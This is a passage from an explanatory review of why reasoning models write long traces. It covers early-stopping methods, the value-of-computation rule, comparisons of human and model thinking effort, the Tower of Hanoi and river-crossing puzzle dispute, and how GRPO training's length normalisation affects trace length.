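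Length alone therefore doesn't explain why the wrong traces repeated numbers more. But the problems in each group could differ in difficulty. Short correct traces probably come mostly from easy problems, and short wrong ones from harder problems that may need more arithmetic. Lee and colleagues had 32 traces for each problem, so they could have compared right and wrong attempts at the same one. The count is also crude. It includes any number that appears three or more times near a plus or equals sign, and a small number like 2 can do that in good working.

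Caldarella and colleagues' most striking result has a similar weakness. After an image-reasoning model first reached the correct answer, the probability that its answer was still correct fell quickly, levelling off at around 20% after about 100 more steps. But these models wrote only about 17 steps on average. Traces that continue for 100 steps past the correct answer are very unusual, and probably come from questions the model could not answer reliably in the first place.

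A better test is to stop a model early and compare the result with its full trace, because the problem stays the same. This test requires a way to decide when to stop without knowing the correct answer.

### Signs that an answer is settled

A natural sign is the model's confidence in its answer. Min and colleagues calculate this as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a forced answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.99, its confidence is the cube root of their product, or about 0.93. Another sign is consistency, where the model gives the same answer several times in a row.

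Neither high confidence nor repetition is a reliable sign on its own that an answer is correct. Min and colleagues found that the answer at the first point in a trace where confidence passed 0.95 was wrong 44% of the time. The first answer to appear three times in a row was wrong 64% of the time. Thresholds that avoided more errors also cut less text.

Without stopping, 42% of the wrong answers that passed the confidence test would later have become correct, as would 55% of those that passed the consistency test, according to the full traces. As a rough estimate from these averages, stopping at the first confident answer would lose about 19 correct answers per 100 traces, and stopping at the first consistent one would lose about 35. These estimates leave out answers that were right at the stopping point and would later have gone wrong, which partly offset the losses.

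Continued reasoning therefore corrects many early answers, even if most checks find nothing. The first answer that sounds certain often comes before the model has finished working through the problem, and the model can reach the same wrong answer several times before finding the mistake.

Caldarella and colleagues also tried stopping their image-reasoning models when the answer stayed the same for several steps. Stopping after five unchanged steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. They report that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, but this increase is harder to trust than the small loss of accuracy because it seems inconsistent with their definitions. Accuracy plus harmful overthinking should equal the share of questions on which the model was right at some point. That total rises from 76.6% to 82.7%, even though a shortened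 trace can't contain a correct answer that the full trace lacks.

Min and colleagues' own method, PUMA, adds a third sign: whether the model has begun to repeat itself. A small separate network compares each step with the one before and marks the later one if the two are close in meaning. PUMA forces an answer only at marked steps, and stops the model if it gives the same answer at two of them with high confidence. It can also stop a long trace that has many repetitive steps in a row. Across five models, PUMA reduced token use by 26.2% on average without lowering average accuracy.

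In the three models with detailed results, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.7 points on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. It rose by 3.3 to 10 points on AIME 2024, but that is only one to three problems out of 30. The overall average gives each set equal weight, so these few problems can cancel out small losses elsewhere. The results suggest that about a quarter of the text in these traces made little difference to the answer.

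PUMA works from outside the network, so it doesn't show whether the model has an internal signal that it is done. Min and colleagues mention studies that look for one. Some track how highly the model ranks the marker that would end its trace, and others train a small classifier to predict from the network's internal values whether the answer is correct. These methods often have to be fitted to a particular model. A successful classifier would show that the information is present in the network, but not that it affects when the model stops.

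### Repeating a calculation or checking it another way

None of these four studies gave the same problems to people, so they don't show how often people would have checked their answers or what kind of check they would have used. The earlier examples of human problem solving give only hints. The person who solved the mutilated checkerboard said this was probably the answer and checked nothing aloud, and de Groot's chess players tried to prove only the moves they already favoured.

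The value of another check depends heavily on whether it can catch errors that earlier checks missed. Suppose a solver's answer has an 80% chance of being right, and a check catches 70% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. If the answer passes, that chance rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 93%. Passing a second, independent check with the same catch rate raises it to 97.8%, and a third to 99.3%. But if the second check repeats the first one's reasoning, it will miss the same errors and the chance will stay at 93%. Even when the checks are independent, each new one adds much less than the last, and at some point another check no longer justifies the effort.

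Checking is also risky if a check sometimes rejects a right answer. If each check does so 2% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 2% after one check and 18% after ten. A solver may recover the right answer by investigating the alarm, but will lose it by accepting the alarm as correct. A model that checks many times can therefore lose a fair number of right answers even if each check is quite accurate.

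School mathematics includes several ways to check an answer without repeating the original working. One is substitution, which means putting the answer back into the problem, for example by adding 526,485 and 197,485 to see whether the sum is 723,970. Substitution is usually quick and often conclusive, but it doesn't work when the answer is a count, such as 2,304, because there is no equation to put the number into.

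The count of 2,304 is easy to check with an estimate. The digits 1 to 8 can be arranged in 40,320 ways, and if about one arrangement in 22 is divisible by 22, there should be around 1,830. That is close enough to make 2,304 believable. This check would expose an answer of 230 or 23,040, but not a slip that turned 2,304 into 2,204.

Solving a smaller version of the problem tests the method rather than the final number. A whole number is divisible by 11 if the sums of the digits in its odd and even positions are equal or differ by a multiple of 11. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, so the two sums have to be 18 each. Eight sets of four digits add up to 18, and each contains two even digits. There are 8 choices for the set that includes the last digit, 2 choices for an even last digit from that set, and 3! × 4! ways to arrange the other digits, which gives 8 × 2 × 3! × 4! = 2,304.

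With only the digits 1 to 4, the same method gives 2 × 1 × 1! × 2! = 4. A person can write out all 24 arrangements in a few minutes and find that exactly four (1342, 2134, 3124 and 4312) are divisible by 22. This check would reveal a fault in the method that redoing the original multiplication could not reveal.

Models sometimes try a second method. R1 did so on the round-table problem, but made the same mistake twice while using the second method. A second method helps only if the solver finds out why the two results disagree.

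Lee and colleagues give an example of a model doing this on another AIME problem, in which a circle of radius 6 touches the inside of a circle of radius 15. The model had put the point of contact in the wrong place, so a distance came out as 24 when the problem required it to be 6. It recognised that this was impossible, went back to what it means for one circle to touch another from inside, moved the point, and solved the problem. Lee and colleagues had trained this model with their own method, which rewards reasoning that leads back to a correct answer. A model with more conventional training tried one set of values after another on the same problem until it reached its length limit.

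Writing and running a program is another way to get an independent result. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins all the nodes in networks of 81 to 120 nodes. They sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one, which was never right when the model worked in text but was right 94.7% of the time when it wrote and ran code. The code replaced the written reasoning, so the experiment didn't test code as a check on it. But the model could clearly write a correct procedure, and running it once as a program would have been far more useful than going through the text again.

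## When to go on and when to stop

After every step, a solver has to decide whether to continue, usually without knowing whether its answer is right. A standard for deciding well makes it easier to compare how people and models decide.

### What another step is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed such a standard in 1991, for computer programs with limited time. It treats a step of thinking like a purchase, which makes sense if the expected improvement in the answer is worth more than the price. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, gives a version that looks one step ahead:

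```
value of computation = E[V(after the step)] − V(now) − κ
```

V is the reward a solver can expect if it stops and gives its best answer. E averages over everything the next step might reveal, and κ is the penalty for taking that step. The solver should go on while the value of the next step is positive and stop otherwise.

Suppose again that a solver's answer has an 80% chance of being right, and that each independent check catches 70% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. A correct answer earns $10, and the solver can correct any mistake it finds. The first check has a 14% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one, so it is worth $1.40 before subtracting its cost. If the answer passes, it is less likely to be wrong, so the next check is worth less.

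| Check | Chance the answer is wrong beforehand | Expected gain | Value if a check costs 60 cents | Value if a check costs 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 140 cents | +80 | +139 |
| 2 | 7.0% | 49 cents | −11 | +48 |
| 3 | 2.2% | 15 cents | −45 | +14 |
| 4 | 0.67% | 4.7 cents | −55 | +3.7 |
| 5 | 0.20% | 1.4 cents | −59 | +0.4 |
| 6 | 0.06% | 0.4 cents | −60 | −0.6 |

A person who would rather have 60 cents than spend a minute checking should check once and stop, while a solver that pays one cent per check should check five times. Both follow the same rule, so a model that checks more often than a person isn't necessarily using a different strategy. But a second check that uses the same reasoning as the first can't catch anything new, so its expected gain is zero and the rule doesn't justify it even at one cent.

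A solver that looks only one step ahead can also stop too early. Half of a long calculation seldom improves an answer, so each step may seem worthless even when the whole calculation would be worth doing.

### Spending time where it helps

People roughly follow this rule when deciding how long to think, though they need not do the calculation. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) measured how long players thought before each move in over 12 million online games. They estimated the value of thinking in a position by having a chess program choose a move after a shallow search and again after a deep one, then measuring how much better the second move was. If both searches chose the same move, the estimated value of further thought was zero.

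Players took longer in positions where the program's deep search helped more, and stronger players did this more. The estimate is indirect because the program doesn't search as people do. It is also an average over a huge number of moves, so it can't show whether a particular player stopped at the right moment. Saving time is also unusually important in online chess, because a player whose clock runs out loses. Someone working at home with pencil and paper has less reason to hurry.

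Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, examined whether models economize in a similar way. Their task is like working out which two of several switches control a lamp, given a record of earlier trials and the rule that connects the two switches to the lamp. A solver can enumerate the pairs of switches and compare each with the record, or it can go through the trials and cross out the pairs that each one rules out. There are 3 possible pairs with three switches and 120 with 16.

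DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 reasoning model mostly checked the pairs one by one when there were few switches, and turned to elimination as the number grew. They used elimination much less when the lamp lit only if exactly one of the two switches was on. Elimination is harder under that rule. Suppose 8 of the 16 switches are on and the lamp is lit. If the lamp needs both of its switches on, the solver can rule out the 8 that are off, which leaves 28 pairs. If it needs exactly one on, 64 pairs remain and every switch is still a candidate.

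Hu and colleagues conclude that the models make good use of limited resources, although nothing in their training explicitly rewarded saving effort. The change of strategy is not strong evidence for this, because versions of the same models without reasoning training changed in the same direction, and any model could have learned from human text that people narrow down a long list of suspects by elimination. The best statistical model of the choices, based on the number of pairs and trials, fitted them only modestly. Still, the result counts against the idea that reasoning models list cases no matter how many there are.

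### Problems that take both of them longer

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, *PNAS*, November 2025) is the best-known evidence of similarity. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven kinds. They compared the time people took with the number of tokens the models wrote, because the models' time depends mostly on the hardware.

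Two of the seven kinds of problem were arithmetic, one written in digits and the other in words. The others were syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, working out relations between things, intuitive judgements about everyday situations, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that changes the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Arithmetic took people the least time and R1 the fewest tokens, while ARC took the most of both.

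Hu and Wang (2026) give the correlations for R1 in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among problems of the same kind, the correlation averaged 0.57, so one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Across the averages for the seven kinds, it was 0.97, though that figure rests on only seven points. De Varda and colleagues found a similar match in five other open models. The match is weaker on the ARC puzzles alone, where Wang calculates correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models.

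The match also holds for questions without a definite answer. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people and six models made content-moderation decisions about pairs of posts, some containing slurs. When a model used twice as many tokens on one decision as on another, people typically took 6% to 21% longer on it, depending on the model. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), R1 wrote more on the everyday reasoning problems that people more often got wrong.

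Question length could be a simpler explanation for some of these results, since long questions take people longer to read and give a model more to restate. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, controlled for question length in a study of abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some facts. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. The solver chooses between two explanations: Alec jumped up in front of everyone, or his phone rang during a performance.

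Arthur chose such problems because their form doesn't show how hard they are. A model could learn that some forms of syllogism are hard and write more whenever it sees one, but the problem about Alec's phone has no such cue. The study had 120 human participants and 160 problems. With length controlled for, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open model.

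DeepSeek-V3, which has no more reasoning training than an ordinary language model, reached 0.20 when the prompt asked it to think step by step. R1 reached 0.33, but with 160 problems the difference could easily be due to chance. Reasoning training may therefore have added little to the match on this task.

Averaging a model's token counts over many runs made them correlate more closely with human times. For gpt-oss-20b, the smaller OpenAI model, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Arthur attributes this to the model exploring several paths. Averaging also removes some of the chance variation in a single trace, and the human times were already averages over about 30 people, so comparing averages is probably fairer.

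### Does the match mean anything?

Hu and Wang summarise three replies that critics published in *PNAS*. One group found that raising a model's effort setting hardly changed its accuracy on most tasks, and that the model wrote long traces even for 2 + 2. They suggested that trace length reflects a learned habit. Another critic argued that the text of a trace need not reflect the computation behind it. The third pointed out that two systems can behave alike but work differently, as a bird and a car do. De Varda and colleagues answered that they claim a regularity in behaviour that needs explaining, not that people and models use the same procedure.

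The example of the bird and the car is a fair warning that much of the match may come from the problems themselves, as with the order of the letters in Simon and Newell's cryptarithm. Any solver that works step by step needs more steps to add three numbers than to add two, whatever the steps are like.

Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on a model's effort setting. They ran the two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven kinds of problem, leaving out ARC. The correlation between the averages for the six kinds was 0.89 at every setting, and the correlations within each kind stayed nearly the same.

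This stability is weak evidence, because the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, the average trace was about as long at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang explain in their methods that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the setting didn't change trace length. They conclude that the setting only caps length and that training fixes how a model spreads its tokens over problems. That is plausible for these two models, but testing whether the match holds at greater effort would require a setting that makes traces longer.

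Their results on easy and hard sums are more informative. They compared addition with subtraction, sums that don't need carrying with sums that do, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the harder version had the longer trace. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the sum was in digits but not when it was in words, and gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern. A general tendency to write long traces wouldn't produce such a specific resemblance.

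Training a model to imitate reasoning traces doesn't seem to be enough to produce the match with human times. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which models trained this way had an average correlation of 0.34 with human times, compared with 0.64 for the reasoning models they imitated. The small model trained on R1's output did divide its traces between exploring and verifying much as R1 does. Together with the correlations, this suggests that such models learn what a trace looks like more easily than they learn which problems need a long one.

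### Attempts that fail

A match across problems doesn't show what a solver does once a problem proves hard. It might give up quickly, or keep going and still fail. Wang examines this separately, using the traces and response times from the study by de Varda and colleagues. The analysis compares attempts at the same problem, so problem difficulty can't explain the difference between successful and failed attempts.

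The table is calculated from Wang's separate estimates for people and models. Each figure is the typical length of a successful attempt relative to a failed attempt at the same problem, measured in seconds for people and tokens for models.

| Task | People's successful attempts | Models' successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive judgements | 11% longer (could be chance) | 28% shorter |
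| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On the ARC puzzles, people who solved a puzzle had usually spent longer on it than people who failed, whereas the models' traces were longer when they failed. The intuitive judgements showed the same pattern, though the difference among people was too small to be certain.

Relational reasoning doesn't fit this pattern, because successful attempts were longer for both people and models. When Wang analysed the two together on the 58 problems they shared, the models' failed traces were again longer than their successful ones. But each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so the result depends on a few traces. The contrast is therefore well supported on the visual puzzles but weak on relational reasoning.

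These findings are compatible with those of de Varda and colleagues because they come from different comparisons. An invented example with two puzzles shows how both can hold. People and the model each solve the easy one 80% of the time and the hard one 40% of the time.

| | Easy puzzle | Hard puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Person, solved | 60 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Person, failed | 40 seconds | 120 seconds |
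| Person, average | 56 seconds | 152 seconds |
| Model, solved | 2,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
| Model, failed | 3,000 tokens | 9,000 tokens |
| Model, average | 2,200 tokens | 7,800 tokens |

On average, the person and the model both take longer on the hard puzzle, so trace length predicts human time across the puzzles. But within each puzzle, the person spends more time on successful attempts, while the model writes more on failed ones.

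Wang's title says that humans disengage, but only some of the people who failed the ARC puzzles gave up or settled for a quick answer. Others worked hard and still got it wrong. People answered by editing a grid on screen, and the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. When Wang took the number of edits into account, the difference in time between successful and failed attempts shrank by about half.

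The models' failed traces also differ in wording from successful ones of the same length. On the ARC puzzles, the failed traces contained more words like "wait" and "hmm", and on relational reasoning they repeated more of their own phrases. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote more when it got relational reasoning problems wrong, so longer output on wrong answers isn't limited to models trained to reason at length.

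Each model attempted each problem only once, so Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle and could not compare one model's good and bad attempts. Successes on ARC were also rare, with QwQ-32B getting 380 of 400 puzzles wrong. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) supports the finding with more suitable data from mathematics and science. Across ten reasoning models, shorter traces were more often correct than longer ones on the same question. The share of steps in failed lines of reasoning predicted errors better than length did.

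Comparing problems of different difficulty gives less consistent results. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's traces on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, into ten groups by length. R1's accuracy was 93.3% in the third and fourth shortest groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. Accuracy hardly varied with length for QwQ and Qwen3, although QwQ had the largest gap between failed and successful traces in Wang's ARC data. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on working out what other people believe, and found that errors clustered in the longest responses, mainly on the hardest of three sets of questions. Whether a long trace suggests an error therefore depends on the model and the task.

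Whether the models' persistence is a mistake depends on whether the extra tokens make a correct answer more likely. A solver decides whether to go on before it knows the outcome, so even a good policy will produce some long failures. De Groot's players sometimes analysed a move for a long time and then chose a bad one. To settle whether the extra tokens help, Wang proposes assigning random token limits to many runs of the same model on the same problem and checking whether its accuracy rises with the limit. If it does, the long failures are an unavoidable result of a useful policy. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra tokens are wasted.

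Motives also differ. A volunteer in an online study gains little by solving one more coloured grid and may be tired or bored, whereas a competitor with a prize to win might persist for hours. Models could therefore persist longer because each step takes less effort, which would be compatible with a human strategy applied at a larger scale. The repetition in failed traces is harder to explain that way, because repeating a phrase is unlikely to be worth even a little effort.

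### Squaring a number

A model that spreads its effort sensibly should use at least as many tokens on a combined task as on one of its parts alone. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) gives an example in which R1 does not. R1 wrote about 300 more tokens when asked to square a number than when asked to add numbers and then square the result, according to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*.

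*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* proposes two general tests. A harder question should take at least as much reasoning as an easier one, and two unrelated questions asked together should take about as much as the two asked separately. If one question takes 1,000 tokens and another takes 2,000, the pair should take about 3,000.

All but the smallest of the ten models passed the first test. The smallest wrote more on easier language questions than on harder ones. The squaring example is therefore unusual, since models usually write more for harder questions. All ten failed the second test, including two designed to control the length of their reasoning.

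The second test is harder to interpret, because the right amount of effort depends on what the solver stands to gain. Students with an hour for two exam questions may well spend less time on each than they would on one question alone. The tests had no human participants, so we don't know how far people's effort on two questions together would differ from the sum of their effort on each alone. A large difference in either direction would still be odd in a solver with plenty of room to write and no other tasks.

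### Hard puzzles and falling effort

The most disputed evidence of a mismatch comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave models four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, whose shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, so 15 for four discs and 255 for eight. Another was a river-crossing puzzle with pairs of actors and agents, in which no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

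The prompt told the models to write out the full list of moves for any solution they considered, so a program could find and test each candidate in the trace. On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found a correct solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. On puzzles of moderate size, it usually tried wrong solutions before finding a correct one, so continuing the search was useful. On the largest puzzles, it found no correct solution and often stuck to an early wrong one.

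Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until they approached the size at which they failed almost every time. From there they wrote less, though they were well below their token limits. The drop was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smallest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, objects that the Tower of Hanoi tests measured how much a model would write. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a solution with about 12 discs. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before that, but argues that they chose to stop early. As evidence, the comment quotes an output in which a model says it will stop to avoid making the list too long.

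Shojaee and colleagues replied in the revised paper that the models made mistakes long before the end of their lists of moves. With eight discs, the solution takes 255 moves, and the first wrong one typically came after about 40. If a model were only shortening its output, it would leave the list unfinished, but the moves it did list would be correct. This reply is convincing for puzzles of moderate size. For the largest ones, they accepted part of the criticism and removed the tests with more than 12 discs.

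Lawsen's objection to the river crossing puzzle was stronger. The boat held three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs, so the original tests marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues now analyse only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

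In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only river crossings that have a solution. The model reliably solved the crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It had the most trouble, and wrote the most tokens, with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

The larger puzzle is easier because it has a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over. Each actor stays beside their own agent throughout. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so the solver has to search for a safe order. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much thought a puzzle needs. The same is true of the Tower of Hanoi, where a fixed rule gives every move and extra discs mainly require more writing.

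Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues consider this result irrelevant because solutions in code are common in training data. They had found that giving a model the procedure in the prompt didn't help it carry out the moves. The two results are consistent if the models can write the procedure but lose track of the discs while following it. A person moving real discs can look at the pegs after a mistake, while a model has to work out where every disc is from its own text.

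Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by asking for a few moves at a time and stating the current position of the discs in each request. Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight discs, so the length of the answer isn't the whole explanation.

They also saw total token use fall on the largest puzzles, but warn that this is misleading in their set-up, because a run ends at the first mistake and so can be cut short early. Tokens per request fell too, which they interpret as the model implicitly recognising that it can't solve the puzzle. When two copies of the model worked together, effort stayed high, and the copies kept moving discs back and forth without breaking the rules or reaching the solution.

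The value of computation doesn't always rise with difficulty, so the drop in effort that Shojaee and colleagues call counterintuitive can make sense. If a solver has almost no chance of success, another thousand tokens are worth almost nothing and it should stop. Some of the people who failed at ARC puzzles seem to have done this. A model that stops for this reason should tell the user that it couldn't find a solution. Giving a wrong answer early saves tokens but leaves the user to discover the mistake.

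How far these patterns hold for models from 2026 is uncertain. The puzzle results come from 2025 models (o3-mini, R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro), so they are a poor guide to how large a puzzle has to be before a current model fails. Arthur and Hu and Wang replicated the match with human response times in 2026, but they used reasoning models from 2025. Wang's comparison of failed and successful attempts also reuses traces from 2025.

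## Why training produces long traces, and what survives shortening

A reasoning model could learn to write long-winded traces during pretraining, from the human text it learns to predict, or during reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers regardless of length. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by changing one stage while keeping the other the same.

### Habits from the first stage

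*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two small base models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Base models have only learned to predict text. Both practised CountDown, in which a player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They began with similarly low scores and had identical reinforcement learning. About 30 steps into the 250-step training, Qwen began to write much longer answers and solve more puzzles. By the end, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

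The researchers looked for four habits of expert human solvers: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. This could explain the gap, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does in some of its successful attempts.

To test this, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of CountDown examples that displayed the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, it matched or beat Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones, so Llama seems to have learned a way of searching from them rather than the solutions themselves. Training on placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30–35%, so extra length alone was not enough.

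When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning then strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened subgoals and working backwards. Qwen's way of checking also changed. Earlier in training it would comment on a failed attempt much as a person might, writing that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high. Later it tried one combination after another until one worked, without commenting on the failures.

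### How human these habits are

Human text is the obvious source of Qwen's habits, but the evidence is indirect. Gandhi and colleagues used a model to classify 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found little backtracking or checking. That is unsurprising if most of the documents are finished solutions, which leave out false starts.

The researchers then picked documents that did show the habits and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. After training on 8.3 million tokens of this material, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. An equally large set with few of the habits helped little. Web text therefore seems to contain enough examples to teach the habits if someone concentrates them. The rewriting model may have added some of its own style, but it also rewrote the comparison set, so style alone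 can't explain the difference.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the network from which R1-Zero was trained. They found that it already wrote remarks like "Aha" and "wait" before reinforcement learning. On a question about Pascal's triangle, it broke off with "Wait, I'm overthinking" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries. Reinforcement learning made such remarks more common in R1-Zero, but they did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

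The first stage also includes some text written by models. Liu and colleagues point out that the training text of Qwen2.5-Math, a related model, included question-and-answer data from chat models. Gandhi and colleagues' CountDown examples came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a model can also learn backtracking from another model.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates habits or selects them

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. In 64 independent attempts, it has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%, chance of solving it at least once. If reinforcement learning then raises the success rate of a single attempt to 60%, it may only have made a rare success common, without giving the model a new ability.

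*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites research in which base models caught up with their trained versions when both had many attempts at each problem. It also surveys work that found internal patterns linked to backtracking in base models. The survey concludes that base models already have these abilities and that reinforcement learning teaches the models when to use them.

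It also cites a study in which trained models found solutions that their base models never produced. The two results may be compatible, because in some experiments reinforcement learning combined simple skills into new ones, provided that earlier training had taught those skills separately. Qin and colleagues' CountDown model moved away from the search procedure it had first imitated, which also suggests that training can do more than select among behaviors the model already has.

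This dispute matters less to the length of traces than it might seem, because reinforcement learning makes habits like writing "wait" frequent enough to fill a long trace, whether or not it creates anything new. A base model that writes "wait" only now and then doesn't produce 20,000 tokens of working.

### Why extra tokens are nearly free

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which works as follows:

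1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, which in the simplest version is 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With two right answers and two wrong ones, the advantages are +1 and −1.
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

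A right answer of 10,000 tokens earns the same reward as one of 1,000. In the formula for the value of computation, this sets the cost of a step, κ, to zero. The solver that paid one cent per check stopped after five. If checks were free, a sixth would be worth making, as would every later check with any chance of finding a mistake. The main limit is the maximum answer length, since a model that reaches it before giving its result gets no reward.

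A model that checks far more than a person would may therefore be doing what its training rewards. This doesn't explain checks that can't find anything new, as in the robe exercise, because the reward neither encourages nor discourages such checks.

Training can still encourage useless text when that text tends to appear in successful answers. If the right result first appears at token 3,000 of a 10,000-token answer, GRPO gives the last 7,000 tokens the same advantage as the first 3,000. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can start a feedback loop. If successful attempts contain slightly more repetition than failed ones, training strengthens the repetition along with the reasoning that led to the result.

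They found some evidence for this when training Qwen3-4B-Base. On the same question, successful attempts repeated their final result more often than failed ones. As accuracy rose during training, so did the number of words associated with checking, both before and after the right result first appeared. The repetition may not have helped, because successful attempts may have reached a result sooner and had more room to repeat it. The loop could operate whether or not the repetition helped.

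### A cheaper way to be wrong

GRPO also has a flaw that particularly affects wrong answers. In step 4, it divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length in tokens. The table compares this with dividing by a constant, here 10,000, for two wrong answers with an advantage of −1.

| | Wrong answer of 1,000 tokens | Wrong answer of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by its own length: penalty per token | 1 / 1,000 = 0.001 | 1 / 10,000 = 0.0001 |
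| Divided by its own length: total penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Divided by 10,000: penalty per token | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Divided by 10,000: total penalty | 0.1 | 1 |

Because GRPO divides by answer length, each token in the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that a token in the short one gets. Training therefore does less to discourage the choices that made the answer long, such as starting over for the fifth time, and wrong answers should get longer. When both answers are right, each token in the short one gets ten times as much encouragement as a token in the long one, so right answers should get shorter.

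Liu and colleagues removed GRPO's divisions by length and by the standard deviation, then compared the corrected method with GRPO on a small Qwen model. Answers got longer under both methods as the model improved. With GRPO they kept getting longer even when improvement slowed, whereas the corrected method limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter at similar accuracy.

The division may have entered some training code by accident. The formula for PPO, an older method, doesn't include it, but Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source versions they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length. One of the five is the code library that Gandhi and colleagues used for both Qwen and Llama. If it gave both models the same bias, that bias can't explain why Qwen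 improved so much more than Llama.

Estimates of the effect vary. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone, and argues that people mistake this growth for learning to reason. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that when a small Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO's division by response length, its wrong answers were longer than its right ones, though harder problems could account for some of the difference.

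*R²PO* (2026) measured a much smaller change. On 100 school mathematics problems, the average wrong answer grew from 281 tokens early in GRPO training to 295 later, while the average right answer stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. In GSPO, a related method, right answers dominate the updates, and the same division makes answers shorter.

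The division probably isn't the main reason traces run to tens of thousands of tokens. It is easy to remove, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* lists seven other methods that don't use it. Developers of closed models rarely publish such details, so outsiders can't tell whether the bias affected those models.

### Cutting the text after the answer

Training a model to write less can show which parts of its trace are necessary. If accuracy stays the same, the text it dropped was probably unnecessary, at least for the problems tested.

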